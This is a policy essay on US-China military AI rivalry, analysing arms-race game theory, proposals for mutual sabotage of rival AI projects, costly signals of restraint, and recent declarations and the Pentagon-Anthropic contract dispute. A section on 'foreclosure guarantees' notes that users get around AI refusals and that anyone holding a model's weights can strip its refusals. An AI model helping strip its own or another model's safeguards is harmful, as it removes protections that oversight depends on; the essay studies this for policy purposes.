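On the public record, most military AI programmes look like parallel modernisation, though the two countries seem to react to each other somewhat in drones and cyber operations. The evidence is thin because both governments keep many of the relevant budgets secret.

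### How much trust does restraint require?

In the stag hunt, the trust that restraint requires depends on the payoffs. If holding back alone is worth 0 and the other three outcomes are worth 4, 3 and 2, restraint is at least as good as arming when the chance that the rival holds back is two-thirds or more. Changing one payoff at a time gives these results:

| Case | Both hold back | Arm alone | Both arm | Hold back alone | Probability of rival restraint needed |
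|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Falling behind is more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 6/7 |
| A mutual build-up is more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Arming alone beats mutual restraint | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |

AI could raise or lower the amount of trust the two countries need to show restraint. If a secret lead in software let a rival disable networks or find missile launchers, lacking that software would be much worse than being a few ships short, and restraint would require far more trust. Restraint would require less trust if AI made accidents and unintended wars more likely, because a mutual build-up would then be less attractive.

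The last case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which reassurance alone would fail. The two countries would also need a way to punish cheating or reduce the gains from it.

The two governments may have different aims, and modest doubt about each other's aims can be enough to make both arm. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing wants dominance and will arm regardless. It also thinks that if Beijing only wants safety, there is a 90 per cent chance that Beijing will trust Washington enough to hold back. The overall chance of Chinese restraint is then 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 per cent. This is just below the two-thirds Washington needs to hold back itself, so it arms even though it thinks Beijing probably only wants safety.

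### A problem of trust or a conflict of aims?

Many Chinese scholars describe a problem of trust. Xiao wants the two governments to stop treating AI as a zero-sum or existential struggle and to compete within predictable limits. Each would name the sensitive areas closed to cooperation and avoid constantly expanding them. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, calls lack of trust the main obstacle, because even a well-meant proposal can look like a competitive move.

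Cai and Zhang (2024), in *Escaping the Trap*, put more weight on the technology. They argue that AI has changed the traditional arms race by speeding up the flow of information and altering how each side weighs costs and benefits. Governments that do not adapt could fall into "five mutually reinforcing traps", so escaping only one might not be enough. Washington names China as its strategic competitor and wants to keep its lead, while Beijing sees American AI weapons as a means of containing China and upsetting the strategic balance. Cai and Zhang want the two countries to find ways to compete and cooperate at the same time.

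This reading explains how both countries can feel threatened at once, but it can make the conflict look like a misunderstanding that better communication would remove. The two governments disagree about Taiwan, for example, even though each understands the other's position quite well, and Xiao's proposals do not mention the island.

Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*, accepts part of this objection. Qi, a scholar at Peking University, warns that the two countries could "win the race but lose security", but sees more than a security dilemma because both governments also want to use AI to change the balance in their own favour. That makes the situation worse than one in which each only wants to protect what it has. In the game, each country's best outcome may be to arm alone. Even so, Qi thinks they could cooperate to prevent accidents and misjudgements, since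 neither gains from a war started by a faulty system.

Some American writers see a real conflict between the two countries' aims. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants a different world order and is planning to invade Taiwan. They say American courts would enforce a treaty on AI, but the Communist Party would ignore it, as Germany ignored the Treaty of Versailles. They also argue that inspectors could not check compliance, because the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They therefore want the United States to deny China advanced chips and to move as fast as possible.

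Dodge and Hochberg's point about inspection is their strongest, and it is consistent with Vaynman and Volpe's forecast that AI will fall into the dead zone for arms control. Their claim that China wants limits because it is behind is weaker evidence of bad intentions, since a country that was behind and only afraid would want limits too. The United States has also left arms agreements, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, so Chinese officials have their own reasons to doubt that a treaty would last. If Beijing is mainly afraid, the policy that Dodge and Hochberg recommend would make it more afraid.

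American policy contains both views. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for "global dominance" in AI, while Dodge and Hochberg complain that the administration's 2026 defence strategy treats a peace acceptable to China as possible. In a commentary from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Cai says three American administrations have all treated China as the main competitor in AI. She expects more pressure on Chinese models to backfire by encouraging a global system built on open-source models in place of American ones.

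Both readings can be partly right. Talks cannot remove the conflict over Taiwan, but neither country's position on Taiwan requires it to keep the other uncertain about whether its software is used to find nuclear missiles.

### Would fear of a decisive lead cause an attack?

A country that expects to fall permanently behind may launch a preventive attack before that happens. The AI lead most likely to prompt one would come from superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than people at almost every mental task. Some writers think the first country to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the country could impose its preferred outcomes and stay ahead.

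In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, and conclude that this makes racing self-defeating. China would have reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project succeeded, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The United States could avoid this risk only if its rivals had not understood what was at stake, if it could hide the project, or if China thought it could win the race itself. Katzke and Futerman consider secrecy unlikely because the data centres would be too large to hide. If security were weak, rivals could also steal the results, and the United States would lose its lead.

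They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, their name for the stag hunt, because a race could also end in war, loss of control over the system or the collapse of democracy at home. They value mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, a mutual race at 1 and holding back alone at 0. On those numbers, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is above one in nine. This supports their claim that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

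The result depends on how bad a mutual race is compared with losing one. If holding back alone is worth −50, because the loser falls under its rival's control, the level of trust needed to justify restraint rises from 11 to about 86 per cent. If a mutual race is also worth −50, restraint is the better choice at any level of trust above zero. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore persuasive only to a government that thinks racing is about as dangerous as losing. In another of their examples, a less worried government puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10 per cent and considers that loss no worse than letting a rival build one. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that its rival would too.

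Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that fear of a rival's growing power has led to preventive wars before, but they give several reasons to doubt that a government would attack a rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyber attacks might not stop a programme, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres over apparently harmless research is hard to imagine. They think an attack would become more likely if one country could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

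In a partial precedent, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964, before it could test a bomb. They decided against it, and China tested one in October 1964. They held back even though China did not yet have nuclear weapons to retaliate with, as it does now, which suggests that governments are cautious about preventive attacks on major powers.

Arbel and Tokson give another reason to doubt that a country would need to strike. Leads in AI have usually been short. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. A government that expects to catch up within months has little reason to risk a war. Self-improving AI might produce a lasting lead, but Arbel and Tokson expect limits on hardware and electricity to slow it down.

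### The proposal for mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They think no country would try to gain a decisive lead in AI because it would expect its rivals to stop it, first with spying and covert sabotage, then with cyber attacks on its data centres or their power supply and, as a last resort, with bombing. They believe this threat already exists and that governments should make it more stable, for example by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities.

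Mutual assured AI malfunction works differently from mutual assured destruction. A nuclear power can wait until after an attack to retaliate, and an attack is hard to miss. A state that plans to sabotage a rival's AI project has to act before the project succeeds, without knowing exactly when that will be. Rendall and colleagues point out that existing measurements of AI capabilities are often wrong. A government unsure how close its rival had come would be tempted to act early.

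Sabotage may also fail to do enough damage. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed Iranian centrifuges without starting a war, but it only delayed Iran's nuclear programme. An AI developer could restore its models from copies, and its researchers would still know how they built them. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's reply to the proposal, cited by Rendall and colleagues, is titled "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". Bombing data centres would be more effective, but a threat to do so would be harder to believe because the target could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

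Preparing for sabotage could worsen the security dilemma. Each country would need to keep spies and malicious software inside the other's AI facilities in peacetime, and each would respond by hiding or hardening its own facilities. Those facilities might also run military systems, so an attack meant only to slow research could look like the start of a war. The threat of sabotage could still discourage an open bid for dominance, since even a small chance of losing a very expensive project might matter. But it seems more likely to produce repeated low-level sabotage than a stable balance.

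### Telling a spiral from a contest

Much of the evidence each side cites fits both explanations. A state may buy drones after its rival does because it is afraid or because it wants to dominate. For either reason, it might also call for limits on AI while it is behind.

How a state behaves when its rival slows down is more revealing. The Pentagon's Replicator drone programme fell well short of its target. Once Chinese planners understood the shortfall, the PLA's purchases should have eased if fear of American drones was driving them, and continued if China had its own schedule or wanted an advantage. The test is imperfect because Washington soon asked for far more money, and Chinese planners may have expected that.

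What each side buys would also help show whether it fears attack or wants territory. Purchases that protect a country's own forces, such as air defences and spare command networks, suggest fear of attack more than purchases that mainly help it seize territory. Taiwan complicates this, since Chinese landing ships would be strong evidence of a plan to take the island but weak evidence of wider ambitions.

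Superintelligence may offer a clearer test. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to build it. If China began a crash programme soon after an American one, this would suggest that the American effort had helped to cause the race. If China began one while the United States was verifiably holding back, the case that conflicting aims drive the race would be much stronger.

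Internal documents would be the best evidence, because officials have less reason to disguise their motives when they write to one another. The PLA's procurement notices show what its units want to buy but rarely why. A Chinese planning paper would support the spiral model if it justified a targeting system by the need to survive an American first strike, and the other model if it justified the system by the chance to win a war over Taiwan before the United States could intervene.

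## Why is a promise of restraint about AI hard to believe?

It is hard to tell from software what it is meant for. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) argues that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, make a state's aims even harder to judge because they make it cheaper to adapt civilian software for military use. A government can try to overcome a rival's doubts by attaching a sacrifice or penalty to its promise of restraint. Whether that works depends on who bears it, when, and what a government would gain by lying.

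### Four costs that can back a promise

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon described two ways to make a signal costly. A state ties its hands when it does something that will hurt it later only if it breaks its word, such as making a public pledge. It sinks costs when it spends money up front that it cannot recover whatever it does next.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, distinguishes these costs by when the state pays and whether the payment depends on its later behaviour, which gives two more kinds. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever the state does, like the yearly bill for running a nuclear base in an ally's country. A state pays reducible costs now but can recover them through its later actions. Quek's example is a bomb shelter, which is expensive to build but reduces a country's losses if it fights, and so makes its threat to fight more believable.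 A state that wants to promise restraint instead needs a payment it can recover by not attacking.

| Cost | When the state pays | Does it depend on keeping the promise? | A military AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | A president publicly pledges never to use AI for a first strike |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | A government builds an expensive centre for testing autonomous weapons |
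| Instalment cost | Later | No | An army pays staff every year to check each target that software proposes |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers the payment if it keeps the promise | A government stores AI chips abroad and forfeits them if it attacks first |

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, was an early attempt to apply these four costs to AI. Its examples include votes in international bodies (tied hands), licensing rules for algorithms (sunk costs), continuing checks on the use of AI chips in data centres (instalment costs) and investment in models whose reasoning people can follow (reducible costs).

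Some measures meant to signal restraint show only that a state is careful. An army that plans to attack also wants reliable weapons, so a new testing centre may show a rival only that the weapons will work. A signal is also weak if the state would have done the same thing anyway. For example, governments and companies already want AI models to follow their instructions, so spending on that research reveals little about what the instructions will be.

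CSET also warns that signals can do unintended harm and be misread. When Washington presents its AI as democratic, it shows commitment to certain values but invites charges of hypocrisy and may alienate partners who do not share those values. A rival may also read a company's signals as the government's. W. Xiao's 2025 dissertation at Columbia University found that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

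### Why an aggressor would pay more for trust

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026), of the research organisations GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, consider whether the United States could convince a rival that it would not abuse a lead in AI. They take the hardest case, in which the United States is about to build AI that outperforms people at most or all mental tasks and gives it a decisive strategic advantage. A rival might fear that Washington would then threaten its survival as a state, which they call "trampling", and might start a preventive war to stop it. Patell and Guest are unsure that such an advantage is possible, but a rival's belief in it could be enough to cause a war.

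Suppose a state is either restrained, meaning it would never abuse a decisive lead, or aggressive, meaning it would. Winning the rival's trust is worth 10 to either type because it avoids a preventive war. Breaking the promise of restraint later is worth another 50 to the aggressive type and nothing to the restrained one. The restrained state would therefore give up at most 10 to win trust, while the aggressive one would give up as much as 60.

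| Upfront cost | Restrained state | Aggressive state | What payment tells the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Pays | Pays | Nothing |
| 30 | Refuses | Pays | The state is aggressive |
| 70 | Refuses | Refuses | Neither type would pay |

A state that means to keep its promise of restraint cannot prove this by paying a cost upfront, because a state with worse intentions has more to gain from looking harmless and would pay at least as much. Mobilisation differs because a serious government will pay more than one that is bluffing. Costs paid in instalments fail for the same reason as upfront costs, since both types of state would have to pay them whether or not they kept the promise.

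A penalty for breaking the promise can work, but only if it exceeds the 50 that the aggressive state gains by breaking it. If the penalty is 40, the state makes the promise, waits until it has its lead, then breaks the promise and nets 10 from the breach. If the penalty is 60, it would lose 10 by a breach, so it keeps its promise. A reducible cost works the same way, with the forfeited deposit as the penalty.

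With a penalty above 50, both types make the promise and keep it. The rival still doesn't know which type it faces, but it doesn't need to, because either type will keep the promise. Patell and Guest find one exception. If an aggressive state is so afraid of leaving its lead unused that it would rather fight now, and the penalty is above 60, it won't make the promise. Only a restrained state would then make it, so the promise reveals the state's type.

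### When the penalty shrinks or the government changes

The penalty for breaking a promise has to be large after the state has gained its lead, when it is tempted to break it. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. Today, the United States could lose allies, trade and votes by breaking a major promise. A country with a decisive lead might not need the allies or fear the loss of trade. If its economy had grown tenfold, a forfeit that was once a tenth of its yearly output would be only one per cent. A penalty worth 60 when the government made its promise might be worth only 20 when it was tempted to break it.

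Domestic punishment is also uncertain. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would turn on a president who broke a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. But they also cite Takei's (2025) survey experiment on reputation and assurances in East Asia, which concluded that the prospect of a penalty for breaking assurances can make them credible. Levy and colleagues (2015) found that leaders lose public support when they promise to stay out of a conflict and then enter it. Still, a penalty large enough to matter in an ordinary crisis may be far smaller than the gain from permanently dominating a rival.

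A sincere promise may also fail because leaders cannot bind their successors, as Jervis noted. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem. Before dismantling Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, Muammar Gaddafi sought and received assurances that Washington would not press for regime change. In 2011, under a different president, the United States joined a military intervention against him. Bismarck had earlier calmed Germany's neighbours for years with treaties and limited aims, but his successors undid much of that work. A leader may also change while in office, and the prospect of unmatched power is a likely cause.

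According to Patell and Guest, a rival that is certain the United States will get a decisive lead will refrain from preventive war only if the chance that the United States turns aggressive is no greater than the rival's loss from the war divided by its loss from abuse of that lead. If the loss from war is 30 and the loss from abuse is 100, the limit is 30 per cent. Suppose the rival trusts the present government completely but thinks that each presidential election has a 10 per cent chance of producing a leader who would abuse the lead. The chance of at least one such leader is 19 per cent over two elections, 27 per cent over three and 34 per cent over four. The rival could therefore accept the risk of waiting if it expected to catch up within two elections, but not if it expected to stay behind for four.

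China would have the same problem if it took the lead. Its leader doesn't face competitive elections, but nobody can be sure what Xi or his successor would do with overwhelming power. Outsiders also find it harder to see who could punish a Chinese leader for breaking a promise, although Quek notes research suggesting that public commitments can bind authoritarian governments as well as democratic ones.

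Institutions could make a change of mind slower and more visible. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, limiting the secrecy of weapons programmes derived from AI, and requiring the president to consult Congress before using force. The consultation requirement would be a large change, because American presidents have often argued that limited strikes need no approval, as the Obama administration did over Libya. Its wording would also matter. One earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might do neither.

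A promise of restraint can alarm the rival it is meant to reassure. If the Pentagon announced that it would use new AI-derived weapons only in response to aggression, Chinese officials might mainly conclude that the weapons were coming.

### How much reassurance is enough?

A rival is unlikely to be certain that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would abuse it. Patell and Guest argue that these doubts make restraint more practical, because the United States only needs to reduce the rival's fear enough that waiting looks better than war.

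Suppose the rival puts the chance of a dominating lead at 0.8, the chance that the United States would abuse it at 0.5 and the resulting loss at 100. Its expected loss from waiting is 0.8 × 0.5 × 100, or 40, so it would accept a preventive war with a loss of 30. If signals of restraint reduced the chance of abuse to 0.3, the expected loss from waiting would fall to 24 and the rival would wait, even though it still thought abuse quite possible. It would wait whenever it put the chance of abuse below 0.375.

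Lowering the chance of a lead could have the same result. If the rival's estimate of that chance fell from 0.8 to 0.5 while its estimate of the chance of abuse stayed at 0.5, its expected loss would be 25. American boasts about imminent superintelligence and global dominance raise both estimates. A rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does.

This is the most useful part of the argument because it replaces an impossible demand for proof with a matter of degree. It also makes success hard to measure, since Washington cannot observe Beijing's estimates. Patell and Guest concede that Washington might not learn that its assurances had failed until it was too late. Regular talks could show whether fear was rising, even though a state can give private assurances whether or not it means them.

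Some Americans would call all this a concession to an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that its purpose is to spare the United States a war, and that Washington sometimes shaped its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than to win. Their reply depends on how likely preventive war is. In the model in Kydd and McManus's *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, assurances are necessary only when war would follow without them. If Rendall and colleagues are right that an attack on a nuclear power's data centres is hard to imagine, then sacrifices made to prevent one are less worthwhile. Patell and Guest also admit that rivals who saw Washington making commitments might press for unreasonable ones.

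### Making abuse impossible

A state might avoid the problem of penalties by removing its own ability to abuse a lead, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The guarantee could limit an AI system's capabilities, for instance by ensuring that the system never learns to design a disarming weapon. Or it could shape the system's propensities, so that it refuses to help with such a weapon even when its own government asks. A rival that could be sure of the guarantee would not need to worry about who won the next election or how much the state stood to gain from abusing its lead. Patell and Guest identify four obstacles to such a guarantee.

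Developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse harmful requests, and users keep finding ways around the refusals that developers build in. Dangerous skills may also emerge as a by-product of general ability, so a developer would have to find and remove them.

A US promise of restraint would be hard for China to verify. China would have to believe that the systems it knew about lacked the dangerous ability or would refuse to use it, and that the United States had no secret systems. One inspection would not be enough, because anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can cheaply remove its refusals afterward. Ruling out secret systems might mean tracking much of the computing power in the United States.

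**Dual-use inventions.** An AI system that refused every military request could still help invent a material or sensor that made a first strike easier. Blocking all such research would also block valuable civilian science.

AI systems help to build later ones, so a guarantee of restraint has to carry over from each system to the next. Each system would have to refuse to help build any successor that lacks it. This would be even harder than steering a single system, and it could be dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong. The same method could also lock in bad principles.

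These obstacles make a complete guarantee unrealistic for now, but a partial one could still help, because anything that makes a disarming strike harder lowers the rival's expected loss.

### Do people believe assurances?

Researchers have tested threats more often than promises of restraint. The closest evidence on China and the United States comes from *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), who surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents read about a hypothetical crisis in 2025 in which Beijing demands that Washington recognise Chinese sovereignty over the islands that Japan administers as the Senkakus and China calls the Diaoyu. China's leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses.

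The experiment randomly varied whether respondents read that the United States or China had the stronger forces in the region. It also varied whether they read that China had kept a 2020 deal with Vietnam to divide the Paracel Islands or had gone on to press Vietnam for more. When China was stronger, respondents found its threat more believable and its assurance less so. When it had kept the earlier deal, they found its assurance more believable. They were also more willing to accept the demand when they believed both the threat and the assurance.

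For AI, power matters most to whether a promise is believed, because a lead is a form of power. As one country pulls ahead, its promises should become harder to believe even if its intentions haven't changed. Past behaviour can help, since Cebul and colleagues argue that a state can build a reputation for restraint without making its threats less credible. But that reputation can disappear quickly. In October 1950 American troops crossed the 38th parallel in Korea, which convinced Mao that the United States was aggressive and led him to dismiss its later promises.

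The study surveyed ordinary Americans about China in a crisis over islands, so it is limited evidence of how Chinese officials would judge American promises about AI. Results were similar among the respondents who most resembled policymakers, but a single example of good behaviour may be less likely to persuade officials who have spent their careers studying a rival. The general pattern fits the historical record. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) finds that strong states get their way through coercion only about a third of the time, and argues that they often fail because their targets expect punishment even if they comply.

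Quek's experiments show how the size and type of a cost affect whether people believe a threat. In December 2017 he gave 1,707 American adults a story in which Country X threatens war unless Country Z leaves a disputed territory. Each person saw one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

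| Type of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more believable only when it was reducible, meaning X could recover it. For the other three types, a low cost scored slightly below no cost, though the gap was small enough to be chance. A high cost clearly made the threat more believable for sunk, tied-hands and reducible costs. For instalment costs, the difference between a high cost and none could also have been chance, perhaps because people discount future payments.

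If promises work like threats, small gestures of restraint may achieve nothing, and a government would do better to make one expensive commitment than several cheap ones. But the parallel is loose, because respondents believed a threat more after X had sunk a high cost, whereas in Patell and Guest's model a sunk cost should not make a promise about a decisive lead more believable. Survey respondents may find a visible sacrifice convincing without considering who else would have made it.

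An earlier study, *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016), casts doubt on whether people who receive a signal notice its cost at all. Participants played a bargaining game for real rewards, online and in a laboratory at MIT. Players with a stronger motive to fight were more likely to pay for a signal, as theory predicts, but their opponents were just as likely to back down without the payment as with it. Threats that cost nothing worked on 51 per cent of the online players and 56 per cent of those at MIT. A government that makes large sacrifices to show restraint may therefore overestimate how much its rival has learned from them.

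### Smaller gains, hidden breaches

Most military AI offers far less than a decisive lead. Cheating on a limit for autonomous drones might win an advantage in one battle, and the victim could still retaliate. Suppose that breaking the promise is worth only 5 to an aggressive state, while trust is still worth 10 to both types. An upfront sacrifice still can't prove restraint, since the aggressive state would accept a loss of up to 15 and the restrained one only 10. But a penalty for breaking the promise now needs to exceed only 5, and lost trade, angry allies or a matching build-up by the rival could easily do that much harm.

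Giving up a weapon can also distinguish a defensive state from an aggressive one in this case. Suppose a long-range drone force is worth 2 to a state that wants only to defend itself and 20 to one that plans to attack, even if its rival is on guard. If winning the rival's trust is worth 10 to either state, the defensive state gains 8 by scrapping the force, while the aggressive one would lose 10 and so keeps it. As with Jervis's submarine hunters, an aggressor loses more than a defender by giving up the weapon, whereas a payment of money would be the same loss for both.

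With ordinary weapons, detecting a broken promise is harder than punishing it. If a country secretly let its drones choose their own targets, it could be punished only if someone found out. If the gain from cheating is 5 and the penalty is 20, cheating is worthwhile whenever the chance of discovery is below 25 per cent, and for a software update the chance could well be lower than that. By contrast, a country that used a decisive lead to crush a rival would do so in full view, but would be difficult to punish.

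The United States and China may also disagree about whether either has broken a promise, because, as Lonergan notes, they have struggled to agree on what human control over AI-enabled weapons means. A promise to stop if the other side stops is weak when a force may not be able to stop in time. Lonergan adds that delegating decisions to AI agents could undermine reassurance if commanders cannot easily reverse those decisions, or even if the adversary is unsure whether they can.

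War brings back a smaller version of the power-shift problem. In peacetime, a state that breaks a limit on autonomous weapons might gain 5 and lose 20 in trade and reputation. In a war over Taiwan, jamming could cut the links between drones and their pilots, so letting the drones choose their own targets might be worth 15. The penalty might fall to 10 because trade would already have stopped. The main deterrent left would be the fear that the other side would break the limit too, and it might already have done so.

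## What signals of restraint have Washington and Beijing sent?

Washington has published rules for autonomous weapons since 2012, and Beijing has set out positions on them since 2018. They have also made a few joint statements since 2024. How much any of these reassures a rival depends on what the government that made it gave up and whether the rival could check it.

### The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

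The oldest signal is Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon rule from November 2012 that the Biden administration updated in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must usually approve an autonomous weapon before it is developed and again before troops receive it, but the directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Some weapons are exempt from the review, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive it in an emergency.

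These reviews take time and staff for every new weapon, so they are an instalment cost in Quek's terms. The Pentagon has its own reasons to conduct them, though, because officers do not want weapons that attack the wrong target. Chinese officials can read the directive, but they cannot see which weapons the reviewers have approved, refused or exempted. It would also be hard to show that Washington had broken the rule, since "appropriate" has no fixed meaning.

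In February 2023 the State Department proposed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy to other governments. Those that endorse it promise legal reviews, testing, training and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. By the end of 2024, 58 had endorsed it. The declaration is not binding, and its promises are more about using military AI carefully than about limiting it.

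The first draft of the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy asked states to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons, which could have covered AI in early-warning systems as well as the launch order. Washington dropped that line from the version that governments endorsed in November 2023. China did not endorse the declaration. Washington had written the text and many of the first endorsers were its allies, so for Beijing, signing would have meant joining a rival's project.

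### China's principles and its no-first-use pledge

At United Nations talks in Geneva in April 2018, China said it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban would not have constrained the PLA. The definition covered only weapons that were lethal, worked without human intervention from start to finish, could not be stopped once started, killed indiscriminately and learned beyond what their makers expected. The ban would have allowed a drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch. On the same day, the Chinese air force announced a competition for swarms of autonomous drones.

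China's 2021 position paper on military AI called on major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and warned of strategic miscalculation and the "undermining of strategic mutual trust". Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, repeated that major countries should be prudent with military AI and added that AI must always remain under human control. Neither document provides for reporting, inspections or limits on particular weapons. Washington can also infer little from them about Taiwan, because Beijing does not regard using force there as violating another country's sovereignty.

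China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first is a useful comparison. Beijing made it after its first test in 1964, and the words alone were weak evidence of restraint. For decades, though, China also kept a small arsenal and stored most warheads apart from their missiles. A surprise Chinese attack would have required preparations that American satellites might have noticed, and China accepted that its own force was more exposed as a result. Even then, many American analysts were unconvinced, and the Pentagon has questioned in its reports whether the promise would hold if conventional weapons threatened China's nuclear forces. China's new silos and move towards launch on warning have since weakened the physical evidence behind the promise. In 2024 China proposed a no-first-use treaty among the five nuclear powers on the Security Council, without success.

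China's statements on military AI have never had such evidence behind them.

### Votes and signatures

Governments have tried to set common standards for military AI at the United Nations and at a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023.

| Date | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action, The Hague summit | Endorsed | Endorsed |
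| December 2023 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | In favour | Abstained |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action, Seoul summit | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Against | Abstained |
| February 2026 | Declaration, A Coruña summit | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

None of these texts was binding, so states risked little by supporting or dropping them. The United States went from leading the effort to voting with Russia against it within a year of a change of president. This is an example of the type-shift problem, because the earlier votes did not bind the next administration.

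China was more consistent, but the only text it endorsed was the mildest. Its diplomats have preferred to discuss autonomous weapons in the Geneva talks, which work by consensus, so any government, including China's, can block a treaty there.

At A Coruña, in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration. Neither the United States nor China did, so each could point to the other's failure to endorse it. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves while their adversaries did not.

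### One sentence about nuclear weapons

The clearest joint signal came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made the same promise in 2022 and urged China and Russia to match it. American and Chinese officials had also discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, without issuing a joint statement.

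Both leaders gave up little by making the promise, since no president or general secretary wants to let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. Neither side can verify that the other is keeping it, because neither can see into the other's command system, and a breach might come to light only in a nuclear crisis.

The agreement still has some value. Both governments published nearly the same words, so neither can easily claim later that it agreed to something else, and either would be embarrassed if evidence of a breach leaked. Congress also made it American policy, in the defence authorisation act for 2025, that presidential decisions on nuclear weapons require positive human action, and a law is harder to drop than a summit statement.

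### Washington removes barriers

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 treated many of the department's own rules as obstacles. It created a Barrier Removal Board with power to waive requirements that Congress had not written into law, a category that includes Directive 3000.09. It also directed officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts within 180 days.

The strategy did not repeal the directive. OpenAI's agreement to supply models for classified work, announced at the end of February, cited the 2023 version. But a contract that relies on Pentagon policy offers no protection if that policy changes. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that on 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills in June that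 aim to preserve human judgment and accountability in the use of military AI, but Congress had passed neither by late November.

The new contract wording led to a public dispute with Anthropic, which held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk.

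American forces used Claude in the attack on Iran, which began within hours of Trump's ban on Anthropic. Central Command and others used the model to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). Central Command would not comment on particular systems. The government had allowed six months to phase Claude out because partners such as Palantir depended on it, and had already made deals to use OpenAI's and xAI's models in classified settings.

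The reported uses did not necessarily cross Anthropic's lines, which allowed software to help identify targets as long as the weapons were not fully autonomous. The episode's meaning for American restraint depends on why the Pentagon refused to put those lines in a contract. The Pentagon said publicly that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, the limits would not have stopped it from doing anything it wanted to do, and its refusal looks like an attempt to keep its options open. But officials also objected to a private company setting terms for the armed forces, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic's lobbying and ties to Democratic donors had angered the administration. Either motive could explain the refusal even if the Pentagon had no plan for autonomous weapons.

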